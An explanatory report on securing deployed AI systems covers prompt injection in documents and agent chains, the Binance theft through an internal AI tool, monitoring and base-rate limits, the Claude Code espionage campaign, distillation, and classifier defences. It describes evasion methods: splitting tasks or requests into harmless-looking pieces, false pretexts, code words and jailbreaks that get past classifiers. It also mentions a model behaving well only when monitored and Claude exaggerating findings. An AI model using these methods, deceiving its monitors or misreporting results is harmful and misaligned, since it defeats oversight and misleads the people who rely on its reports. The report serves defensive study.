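Consumers now give similar permissions to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended its Dots agents from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager.

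In the United States, a Dot can make purchases through a feature called Wallet if the user approves them, which gives the user a chance to stop a bad purchase. Approval does less to prevent theft of information, because an agent can copy private messages into a web form without buying anything. Dots also keep working after the user closes the app, so the user may not be watching when a Dot opens a hostile page.

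Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses. Unless the company restricts who can write to them, anyone who learns an agent's address will be able to send it text. A single agent can now hold the three kinds of access in the shop example, and most of the product's users have no security team. None of this means that Dots have a known flaw.

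### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and one of its own AI tools had helped them get in. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, follows the attack through Binance's own incident report:

- In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
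- In September a false recruiter approached a second engineer, who later downloaded a job "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.
- On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to break into the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's machine they found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let its holder install software on Binance's systems.
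- On 29 October they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Within four minutes, five of Binance's online wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP, and other currencies followed.

It isn't publicly known how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have given it hidden instructions, or they may have used it just as the second engineer could, since they already controlled that engineer's computer. The case therefore isn't a known example of prompt injection. The tool also played a smaller part in the theft than the opening of *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) suggests. The opening says the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the dates in the article show that they used it to reach two more computers. They carried out the rest of the theft with stolen credentials and an ordinary script.

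Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked tool the only new part of the attack. Segal said in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to install software were all familiar, and that none of them required an AI model. Segal added that people have spent years asking how hackers can use AI, but far less time considering that hackers can use the AI their victims already have.

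The published sequence of events supports Segal's main point. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the fake interviews but no obvious reason to exaggerate the AI tool's role. It is harder to judge whether the tool was essential, because the attackers might have found another way to move between computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and the controls on who can use it, so it evidently thought the old ones were inadequate. An assistant that can act on colleagues' computers is as valuable to an intruder as an administrator's password, even if the company considers it a convenience.

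### New documents, new instructions and other agents

Many assistants answer questions by searching a collection of documents and pasting the best matches into the prompt. Anyone who can add to that collection can therefore write part of the prompt. If a shop adds its suppliers' catalogues, any supplier can plant an instruction in them, and so can anyone who breaks into a supplier's computers. A careful attacker will word the passage containing the instruction to match a question that customers often ask, so that the search keeps finding it.

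Documents can cause a leak even when they contain no hidden instructions. If a manager adds the staff payroll file so that the accounts department can ask about it, a customer may be able to ask about it too, unless the search checks who is asking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a measure that stops a model repeating its training data does not prevent a search from returning files to people who shouldn't see them. They recommend approved lists of sources, labels that record where each passage came from, and separate memories for different users. Some assistants save notes between conversations, and a hidden instruction that ends up in a saved note can affect conversations weeks later, after the shop has deleted the review or email it came from.

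Changes to the system prompt can also introduce flaws. An employee tired of correcting delivery dates might add "follow any notes in the customer's order". The assistant might then obey a customer who types "refund this order in full" into the notes. Another employee might paste in the password for a supplier's website so that the assistant can check stock. Users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt, which would now include the password. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise assuming that attackers may recover the prompt and never keeping secrets in it.

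Links between agents can undo a division of permissions. Suppose one agent at the shop can only summarise customers' reviews, while a second acts on the summaries and can order stock. If a review tricks the first agent into writing "urgent: order 500 units", the reviewer's instruction reaches the second agent without the reviewer contacting it. Tests of either agent alone might find nothing wrong. Willison and Bista's rule works here only if the limit also applies to text derived from the review, so that the second agent treats the summary as the word of an unknown reviewer.

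### Updates as security events

Developers also change the model itself, and the deployer may have little say in the timing. A new version can fix old flaws but also change behavior that the deployer's own safeguards depended on. In an early case, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% on a set of coding problems, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The code may have been no worse, but any software that expected bare code stopped working. An unexpected format can also get past a filter, as the link in EchoLeak did, and an update could make a model start using such a format without any attacker.

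Resistance to attack can also fall, as it apparently did between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Franco's tests. Even an update that only lets a model read longer prompts can make a new attack possible. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a very long prompt with sample conversations where an assistant obeys harmful requests. The attack is impossible if the model can't read a prompt long enough to hold the samples.

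Majumdar and Chavan also work out when repeated testing and repair would eventually remove every flaw. In their model a system starts with N possible attacks. In each round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding any attack that still works, and the developer repairs whatever they find. If no update ever undoes an earlier repair, the chance that at least one attack still works after t rounds is at most

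N(1 − ε)^t.

If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none remain. At one round a week, that would take 19 years, but the number of remaining attacks would at least fall towards zero.

The number of working attacks stops falling if updates undo repairs. Suppose each round also reopens one repaired attack in every 1,000. The number then settles at about 91, where testers find roughly as many attacks as the updates reopen. The real numbers are unknown, and attackers do not choose from a fixed list, but the calculation shows how much depends on keeping old repairs in place. Majumdar and Chavan note that a company may keep a test on file long after its system has started failing that test again. Further training can also disrupt a model's safeguards.

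A deployer therefore has good reason to test again whenever the model, the tools, the documents or the instructions change. The cases above suggest what to include:

- Every prompt injection that has worked before, along with fresh rewordings, placed in each kind of material the system reads.
- The actions the system takes, using a copy with fake money and fake customers, since a harmless-looking answer can accompany a harmful tool call.
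- The format of links, images and code in its answers, and whether the filters still recognise them.
- Requests for other people's records, made from an ordinary customer's account.
- Ordinary requests, to see whether the new version refuses more of them or skips a step where it used to ask for approval.

A small test can detect a large change in how often attacks succeed. At the rates Franco measured for harmful requests reworded once, 50 randomly chosen rewordings would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one success against Fable 5.1, compared with 19% against Fable 5. If the success rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%, however, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce an average of one success before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. A shop is unlikely to run the many thousands of tests needed to tell whether the rate had really changed, but it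 can check in an afternoon whether the assistant can still email the customer list to a stranger.

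## What can developers and deployers see once a system is in use?

Testing can show the furniture shop that an attacker could extract the customer list from its assistant. Someone has to watch the system while it runs to find out whether anyone is trying. Several companies each hold part of the evidence, and skilled attackers arrange their work so that each part looks ordinary.

### What security monitoring consists of

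Monitoring starts with logs, which record what a system did and when. A full log for the shop's assistant would include the customer's question, the reviews and order records the software added to the prompt, the answer, any tool the model used, and the account behind the request. If the log leaves out the reviews, nobody can later trace a strange answer to an instruction planted in one of them.

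Classifiers can block a request as it arrives, but they usually judge one conversation at a time. Analysts therefore also search days or weeks of stored records for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as 500 accounts that share a payment card. Users also report problems. For example, a customer may complain that the assistant keeps recommending something irrelevant, or a researcher may report a jailbreak.

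Some developers also have threat intelligence teams, which follow particular groups of attackers from account to account and exchange technical clues with other companies and the authorities. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its investigators to find 832 accounts that had broken its rules on cyber misuse, and banned them between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Who sees what

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
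|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Prompts and answers from many customers, and the model's internal workings | What people do with the answers, and some traffic that goes through cloud companies |
| Cloud host | Which accounts use the model, how much and from where | Why they use it |
| Software company | The system prompt, search results and tool calls in its own product | The model's internals and attacks on other companies' products |
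| Shop | Refunds, complaints and missing stock | The model's internals and attacks on other shops |

Suppose a fraudster uses the same trick on 40 shops whose assistants run on one model. Each shop sees a refund or two that look slightly odd. The model's developer may see the same wording arrive 40 times, but it can't tell whether any shop paid. To recognise a successful fraud, someone would have to combine the shops' knowledge of the refunds with the developer's knowledge of the repeated wording, and the companies may have no routine way of doing so.

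Rao and colleagues found the same problem in the research they reviewed for NIST. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless deployers monitor that use and report back, and deployers know little about the model. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, several groups tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the group without them failed. A shop does not have such samples either. It may not know which AI systems its staff use, since some will ask a chatbot work questions from a personal account.

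Criminals can exploit this division by stealing an API key, the password that lets a program use a hosted model. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole such keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer received these requests under a genuine customer's key. The customer could have noticed usage that its own staff had not generated, but only if someone was checking.

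### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST researchers held two small workshops by invitation in 2025, one for 33 people from federal agencies and the other for 26 outside experts, and then a larger one for 157 people. They thank about 200 outside experts and put total attendance at over 250, although the numbers they list add up to 216. From the discussions and the 87 papers they reviewed, they drew up six categories of monitoring:

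- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether it provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system affect each other.
- **Security:** where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to people's wellbeing more widely.

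Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussions. Rao and colleagues list only one difficulty as specific to security, which is deceptive behaviour by the model itself. A model might behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue another aim otherwise.

Most of the findings that would help a team looking for human attackers appear under other headings. Under compliance, participants reported that many organisations do not check whether people are breaking their terms of service, for instance by adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse material. Under operations, they said it is hard to keep logs when a system runs across many computers. At the furniture shop, an investigator might have to match records from four companies whose clocks show different times and that share no reference number for each conversation.

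Participants also did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. According to the literature, no central body receives such reports. Each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. Participants thought that incident tracking depended too much on news coverage, so a theft of customer records that the news doesn't cover may never be counted.

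Many of the obstacles are commercial. One participant said that customers see little reason to pay extra for monitoring. Developers under competitive pressure want to release products quickly. A company that reports an incident may harm itself while helping its competitors. Monitoring also costs money, especially if people have to review what the software finds. An organisation without enough AI experts may watch the wrong things and become overconfident.

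The NIST team reports no agreed answer on who should do the monitoring. Workshop participants asked who is responsible for fixing an incident and who can act if monitoring finds a problem. They did not want end users to have to do the monitoring, and they noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events. Some laws now partly answer these questions by requiring certain companies to monitor and report. The findings are best read as a list of difficulties, because the workshops did not measure how common each one is.

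### How many organisations monitor their AI

The available surveys give only a rough idea of how many organisations watch for attacks on their AI systems. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48% of respondents said that their organisation monitored AI systems in production. This monitoring includes checks on accuracy as well as misuse, so the share watching for attacks could be much lower. Only 54% had a plan for responding to AI incidents.

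The sample is also weak. Gradient Flow recruited its 351 respondents through industry partners, online adverts and newsletters, including one belonging to the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI. People who read about AI governance probably work for more careful organisations than average. The published results also give the figure for small companies as 9% in one place and 29% in another, so neither is reliable.

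The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that about a third of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Only 24% of that group had any security practices for the risks, and a third had no plans for any. The low figure is less alarming because some of these businesses had not started using AI. The question covered security practices of every kind, so it does not measure how many businesses monitor their systems.

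### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations in a week, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The alarms would be:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

An analyst who opens an alarm therefore has less than a one in 100 chance of finding an attack. This is the base-rate problem. Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones so heavily that a tiny error rate among them produces far more alarms than the attacks do. At five minutes each, the alarms would take about 840 hours to review, or a week's work for 21 people.

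A classifier that caught every attack would add only five true alarms. Reducing false positives would help much more, but their rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 before half the alarms were real.

The developer can also have a slower, more accurate model check everything the first one flags. If that model kept 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. The gain would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, as they might by flagging a nurse's question about overdoses.

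Grouping alarms by account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, five of those accounts hold all 100 malicious conversations, and analysts look only at accounts with at least three alarms. All five attackers would almost certainly reach that threshold. If false alarms fell at random, fewer than one innocent account would be expected to reach it. In practice, some innocent users, such as a teacher of computer security, might set off an alarm every day, so analysts would see more innocent accounts than that, though still far fewer than 10,000.

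An attacker can defeat this rule by spreading the 100 conversations over 100 accounts. Almost none of those accounts would reach three alarms.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers can also split a job into pieces too small to look suspicious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to divide each break-in into small tasks. Each task, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were carrying out defensive tests.

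The group aimed at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. It then spent ten days working out the operation's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

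Monitoring caught the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic could follow events more closely than it could with an ordinary chatbot, because an agent sends the results of each step back to the model. But Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so investigators could not treat its reports as proof of a theft. The company also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Its logs would not show anything the group did with another developer's model.

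Outsiders could check very little of this account. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

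The method was at least plausible, since researchers at New York University had automated much of a ransomware attack in a similar way earlier that year. The link to China was harder to assess. Klein cited the choice of targets, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and a nine-to-six working day with no weekend activity, but said he could not reveal all the evidence.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-sponsored group would use a major American model when it could build its own system privately. She suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. Whatever its motive, the group chose to work where Anthropic could watch it, so the case is poor evidence of how well monitoring detects attackers who hide more carefully.

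### Mass copying of Claude

Training a model on another's answers, as in model extraction, is called distillation. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax.

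That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach. The companies bought access from resellers that spread requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

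The prompts were not obviously harmful. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaign because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic.

The copying continued after Anthropic detected it. In its September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. It is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the copying had grown or Anthropic had become better at finding it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

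Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because of the safeguards. It turned instead to an older Claude model and a rival American model.

Outsiders had slightly more evidence than in the espionage case. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. This supports part of Anthropic's account, though OpenAI has much the same commercial interest. Anthropic also wrote that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms, but it did not name those companies.

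Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much the copying improved the Chinese models, which is the main question in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* When US officials made a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's logs can support a claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but finding out what those answers contributed to a particular model would require Moonshot's training records.

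### What still goes unseen

Splitting work between AI providers is harder to detect than splitting it between accounts, because no single provider holds all the records. Anthropic's September report describes a network of more than 20 fake dating apps aimed at Americans. Claude wrote the fake partners' messages, about 2.4 million in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies to paid workers, who handled video calls, and a third model produced pictures.

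The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. The AI developers, the app stores and the payment companies each held part of the evidence. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI developers and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided the stores' checks. It also published web addresses and other indicators that any company could compare with its own records, as Beaumont had wanted it to the year before.

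A business customer's contract may require the developer to delete prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators who learn of an attack a week later will have no prompts or answers to search. The developer of an open-weight model can see even less of how it is used.

Even when companies have records, they may not be free to pool them. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing. A bank's lawyers might therefore stop it from sending a suspicious conversation to the developer, even if the developer could match the conversation to attacks on ten other banks.

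### Monitoring and privacy

The argument for more monitoring is that investigators need records. Anthropic could not have linked the separate tasks that made up the espionage campaign, or spotted the copying across thousands of accounts, if it had checked each request without keeping a record.

Reading and storing conversations also puts privacy at risk, because people tell AI systems things they would not tell a colleague. The NIST report gives therapy apps as an example of where models will handle private information. In the base-rate example, staff who read every flagged conversation would open about 10,000 innocent ones to find 95 attacks. The stored conversations would also be valuable to a thief.

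Monitoring can even expose the data of people who never chose to use the product. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. The forwarded material included working passwords, company plans and surveillance footage of a person who was being tracked. Anthropic described some of this material in its public report. The customers had good reason to object to both companies, but the forwarding became public only because Anthropic examined the traffic.

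One way to address the privacy objection is to study conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio tool summarizes how people use Claude without showing individual conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool gives up detail to protect privacy and cannot establish what a user intended. A tool like this could show that questions about breaking into networks had doubled, but an investigator would still need individual records to find out who was asking.

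Another option is to let software do most of the reading. Staff would open a conversation only after several warning signs had appeared on the same account, and the developer would delete unflagged conversations after a fixed period. In the earlier example, the three-alarm rule would reduce the number of accounts under review from about 10,000 to fewer than ten. A shorter deletion period gives users more privacy but makes investigations harder, because a patient attacker could wait for old records to disappear.

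Developers can also look for suspicious patterns in payments, timing and internet addresses before they read any text. Such data was important in exposing the copying campaigns, but it is still personal. Anthropic used the data attached to requests to trace some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and the same method could identify a patient or a journalist.

These limits seem a reasonable trade-off for catching serious attacks, provided that developers keep to them. At present users mostly have to rely on the companies' own assurances that they do, and one participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance checks when compliance failures are so common. A developer could publish how many conversations its staff opened and how many turned out to be malicious. An outside auditor could check both numbers against the access logs and a small sample of cases,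 without reading everyone else's conversations.

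## How is a flaw in a model fixed after release?

After an attack is detected, someone still has to change the system so that the same trick does not work again. For ordinary software, this follows a familiar routine.

Suppose the furniture shop's website accepts an order for minus one sofa and pays the customer the price of a sofa. A programmer finds the line of code that calculates the total and adds a check that the quantity is at least one. Tests confirm that the website now rejects the order and still accepts normal ones. The company that makes the software sends the new version to every shop that uses it. Once a shop has installed this patch, its website rejects every quantity below one.

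### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

The pirate play, which got the shop's assistant to write insults, is much harder to fix. *Securing AI*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), explains that a model's behavior comes from data rather than a programmer's code, so there is rarely a single mistake to correct. The weights that produced the insults also produce the assistant's polite answers about deliveries.

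The developer can train the model to refuse to write insults in a play, but the customer may then ask for them in a song or in Welsh. A check that rejects orders for a negative number of sofas works because the program treats all negative numbers alike. A model may not have learned such a general rule about insults, so training it to refuse one phrasing may not make it refuse another.

Testing a fix is also harder, because a change to the weights can alter answers on other subjects. For example, the model might start refusing to help a drama teacher write a villain's speech. A fix can also make a different attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that stops attackers hiding a tank from an image-recognition system but makes it easier for them to get the system to detect a tank where there is none.

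A fix for a hosted model is often easier to distribute than one for ordinary software, because the developer changes one system and every customer has the fix at once, as happened with EchoLeak. Copies that people have downloaded don't get the fix this way. Lohn and Hoffman point out that customers often adapt a model to their own data. A flaw may then exist in one customer's version and not in another's, and a security team can't tell who is safe just by checking version numbers.

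### The available fixes

Developers and deployers can choose from several kinds of fix and often combine them. The speeds below are approximate and assume a hosted system.

| Fix | Speed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to write, longer to test | Little | A reworded attack gets round them |
| Text-matching rule | Hours | Analysts' time | It catches only the known wording |
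| New or retrained classifier | Days or weeks | Computing, and honest users it blocks | It misses a new kind of attack |
| Further training of the model | Weeks | Computing, and testing everything again | It stops the reported case but not its variants |
| Fewer permissions | Minutes to days | Lost features | Staff later restore the access |
| Limits or bans on accounts | Minutes | Wrongly banned customers | Attackers open new accounts |
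| Return to an earlier version | Minutes, if the old version is ready | Lost improvements | Old flaws come back |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | The whole service | Users move to another model, perhaps a weaker one |

Changing a model's instructions is so easy that people may not test the change properly. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a program that proposed changes to the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and tested each one before accepting it. The program accepted two of eight candidate versions, both meant to stop the model from refusing harmless tasks. One cut such refusals from 33.3% to 26.7%. The program rejected two others because they would have raised unsafe behaviour from an initial 1.1% to 2.2% and 3.3%.

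These percentages are one, two and three cases out of 90, so the differences could be due to chance. The program at first rejected one of the good changes because an error had lost a test case, and one failure in 89 is a higher rate than one in 90. But without a test, someone editing the instructions by hand would have had no reason to suspect the two bad changes.

Companies that sell filters often start with a quick fix and follow it with a better one. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, does this. When a new attack appears, analysts write a text-matching rule in YARA, a format that security teams use to recognise malware. They check the rule against a set of ordinary prompts and release it without retraining anything. Such rules work well against attacks that people copy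 from a template.

Meanwhile, a program applies the new technique to many harmful requests, which gives Cisco examples for retraining its classifiers. A retrained classifier can block something that a customer has been sending for months. Cisco therefore uses shadow testing, in which the new version classifies real traffic without blocking it, and keeps the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble. This testing takes time, and until it ends, only the narrow rule protects customers from the new technique.

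Further training is often said to fix too little. *Patcher* (2026) studies hidden triggers that attackers plant during training. It argues that training against a single reported case usually suppresses the symptom, while the trigger keeps working in other contexts. Model editing, which adjusts selected weights to correct an error such as a wrong date, is often too narrow to repair a general weakness in safety. The paper proposes a rival method, which is a reason to stress these failings, but they match what happens with the pirate and the puppet show.

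Removing a permission, such as access to the refund tool, limits the damage, but the trick still works on the model. It is often the best fix a deployer can make alone, because it doesn't require access to the model. Account bans are weaker against organised attackers, as Anthropic found when Alibaba moved its copying to a new set of accounts.

### How a classifier learns what to block

Developers of hosted models rely heavily on classifiers, because they can replace a filter without touching the model. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for training them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemistry, explaining the properties of household chemicals was allowed and buying restricted ones was not. The training then went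 as follows:

1. A model with no refusal training writes requests on all the listed subjects, with harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Programs translate and reword these examples and wrap some of them in known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents more attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
4. The team adds a large pool of ordinary conversations and trains a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless.

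To cover a new danger, the team edits the list and generates new examples, without having to wait for real attackers to supply them.

The finished system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the model's answer as it appeared and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system cut the answer off.

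A classifier's threshold determines whether it blocks more harmless requests or allows more harmful ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1. A nurse's question about a dangerous dose scores 0.6, and a poisoner's question, with a good cover story, scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both questions, and a threshold of 0.7 allows both. No threshold blocks the poisoner's question without also blocking the nurse's. Only better training, which changes the scores, can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

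Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers. They kept the combination that blocked the most jailbreaks while holding false positives below fixed limits, such as a 0.5-percentage-point increase in refusals in multi-turn conversations.

### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype with very strict settings, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for paying customers to accept.

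A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. However, the best evidence that people could not break the classifiers came from the earlier version, not from this version with its low rate of false positives. The 0.38 figure is based on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic has since acknowledged that one participant in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, found a universal jailbreak for the first generation.

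Attackers had two effective ways to get around these classifiers. They could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by scattering them through a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals, so that a classifier that checked only the answer would treat it as text about food.

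Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained a classifier to read the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that checked every conversation first and passed on only the suspicious ones. Many false alarms from this first classifier were acceptable because each led to a closer check instead of a refusal.

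In the final system, a probe does the first check. A model calculates long lists of numbers as it writes and normally discards them. The probe multiplies those numbers by weights of its own and adds them up to get a score for harm, at almost no extra cost. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

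The probe and the classifier did better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a breach as serious if a single technique got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious breaches per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
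|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the team rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that drop.

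The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had been exactly as weak as the older design, and attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious breach. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with a low-compute classifier in front, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

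By May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues had reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past them almost every time and barely lowered the quality of the answers. Developers had hoped that heavily disguising a request to get past the filter would also confuse the model. In Anthropic's earlier tests, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the loss shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

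Developers keep adjusting classifiers after release, making them stricter or looser. Last summer, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic concedes that this classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers against new threats.

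In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology questions sent users to a weaker model in about 85% fewer cases. The filter still blocked work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Students and patients benefit from the change. Whether attackers also benefit depends on how many harmful requests the new filter misses, which a count of blocked questions doesn't measure.

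### Learning from a single attack

Developers cannot foresee every jailbreak, so it matters how much protection they can gain from seeing one. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this with six kinds of attack and three models. They took one successful example of each kind and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations and ordinary prompts to retrain a classifier that screened requests, and set its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before.

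The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as those using Morse code instead of the example's simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, attacks of both sorts together still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full number. Text-matching rules also worked well against familiar attacks, but their effectiveness dropped more against altered ones.

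These altered attacks were chosen in advance, so the retrained classifier was never tested against an adaptive attacker. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works might find ways to exploit it.

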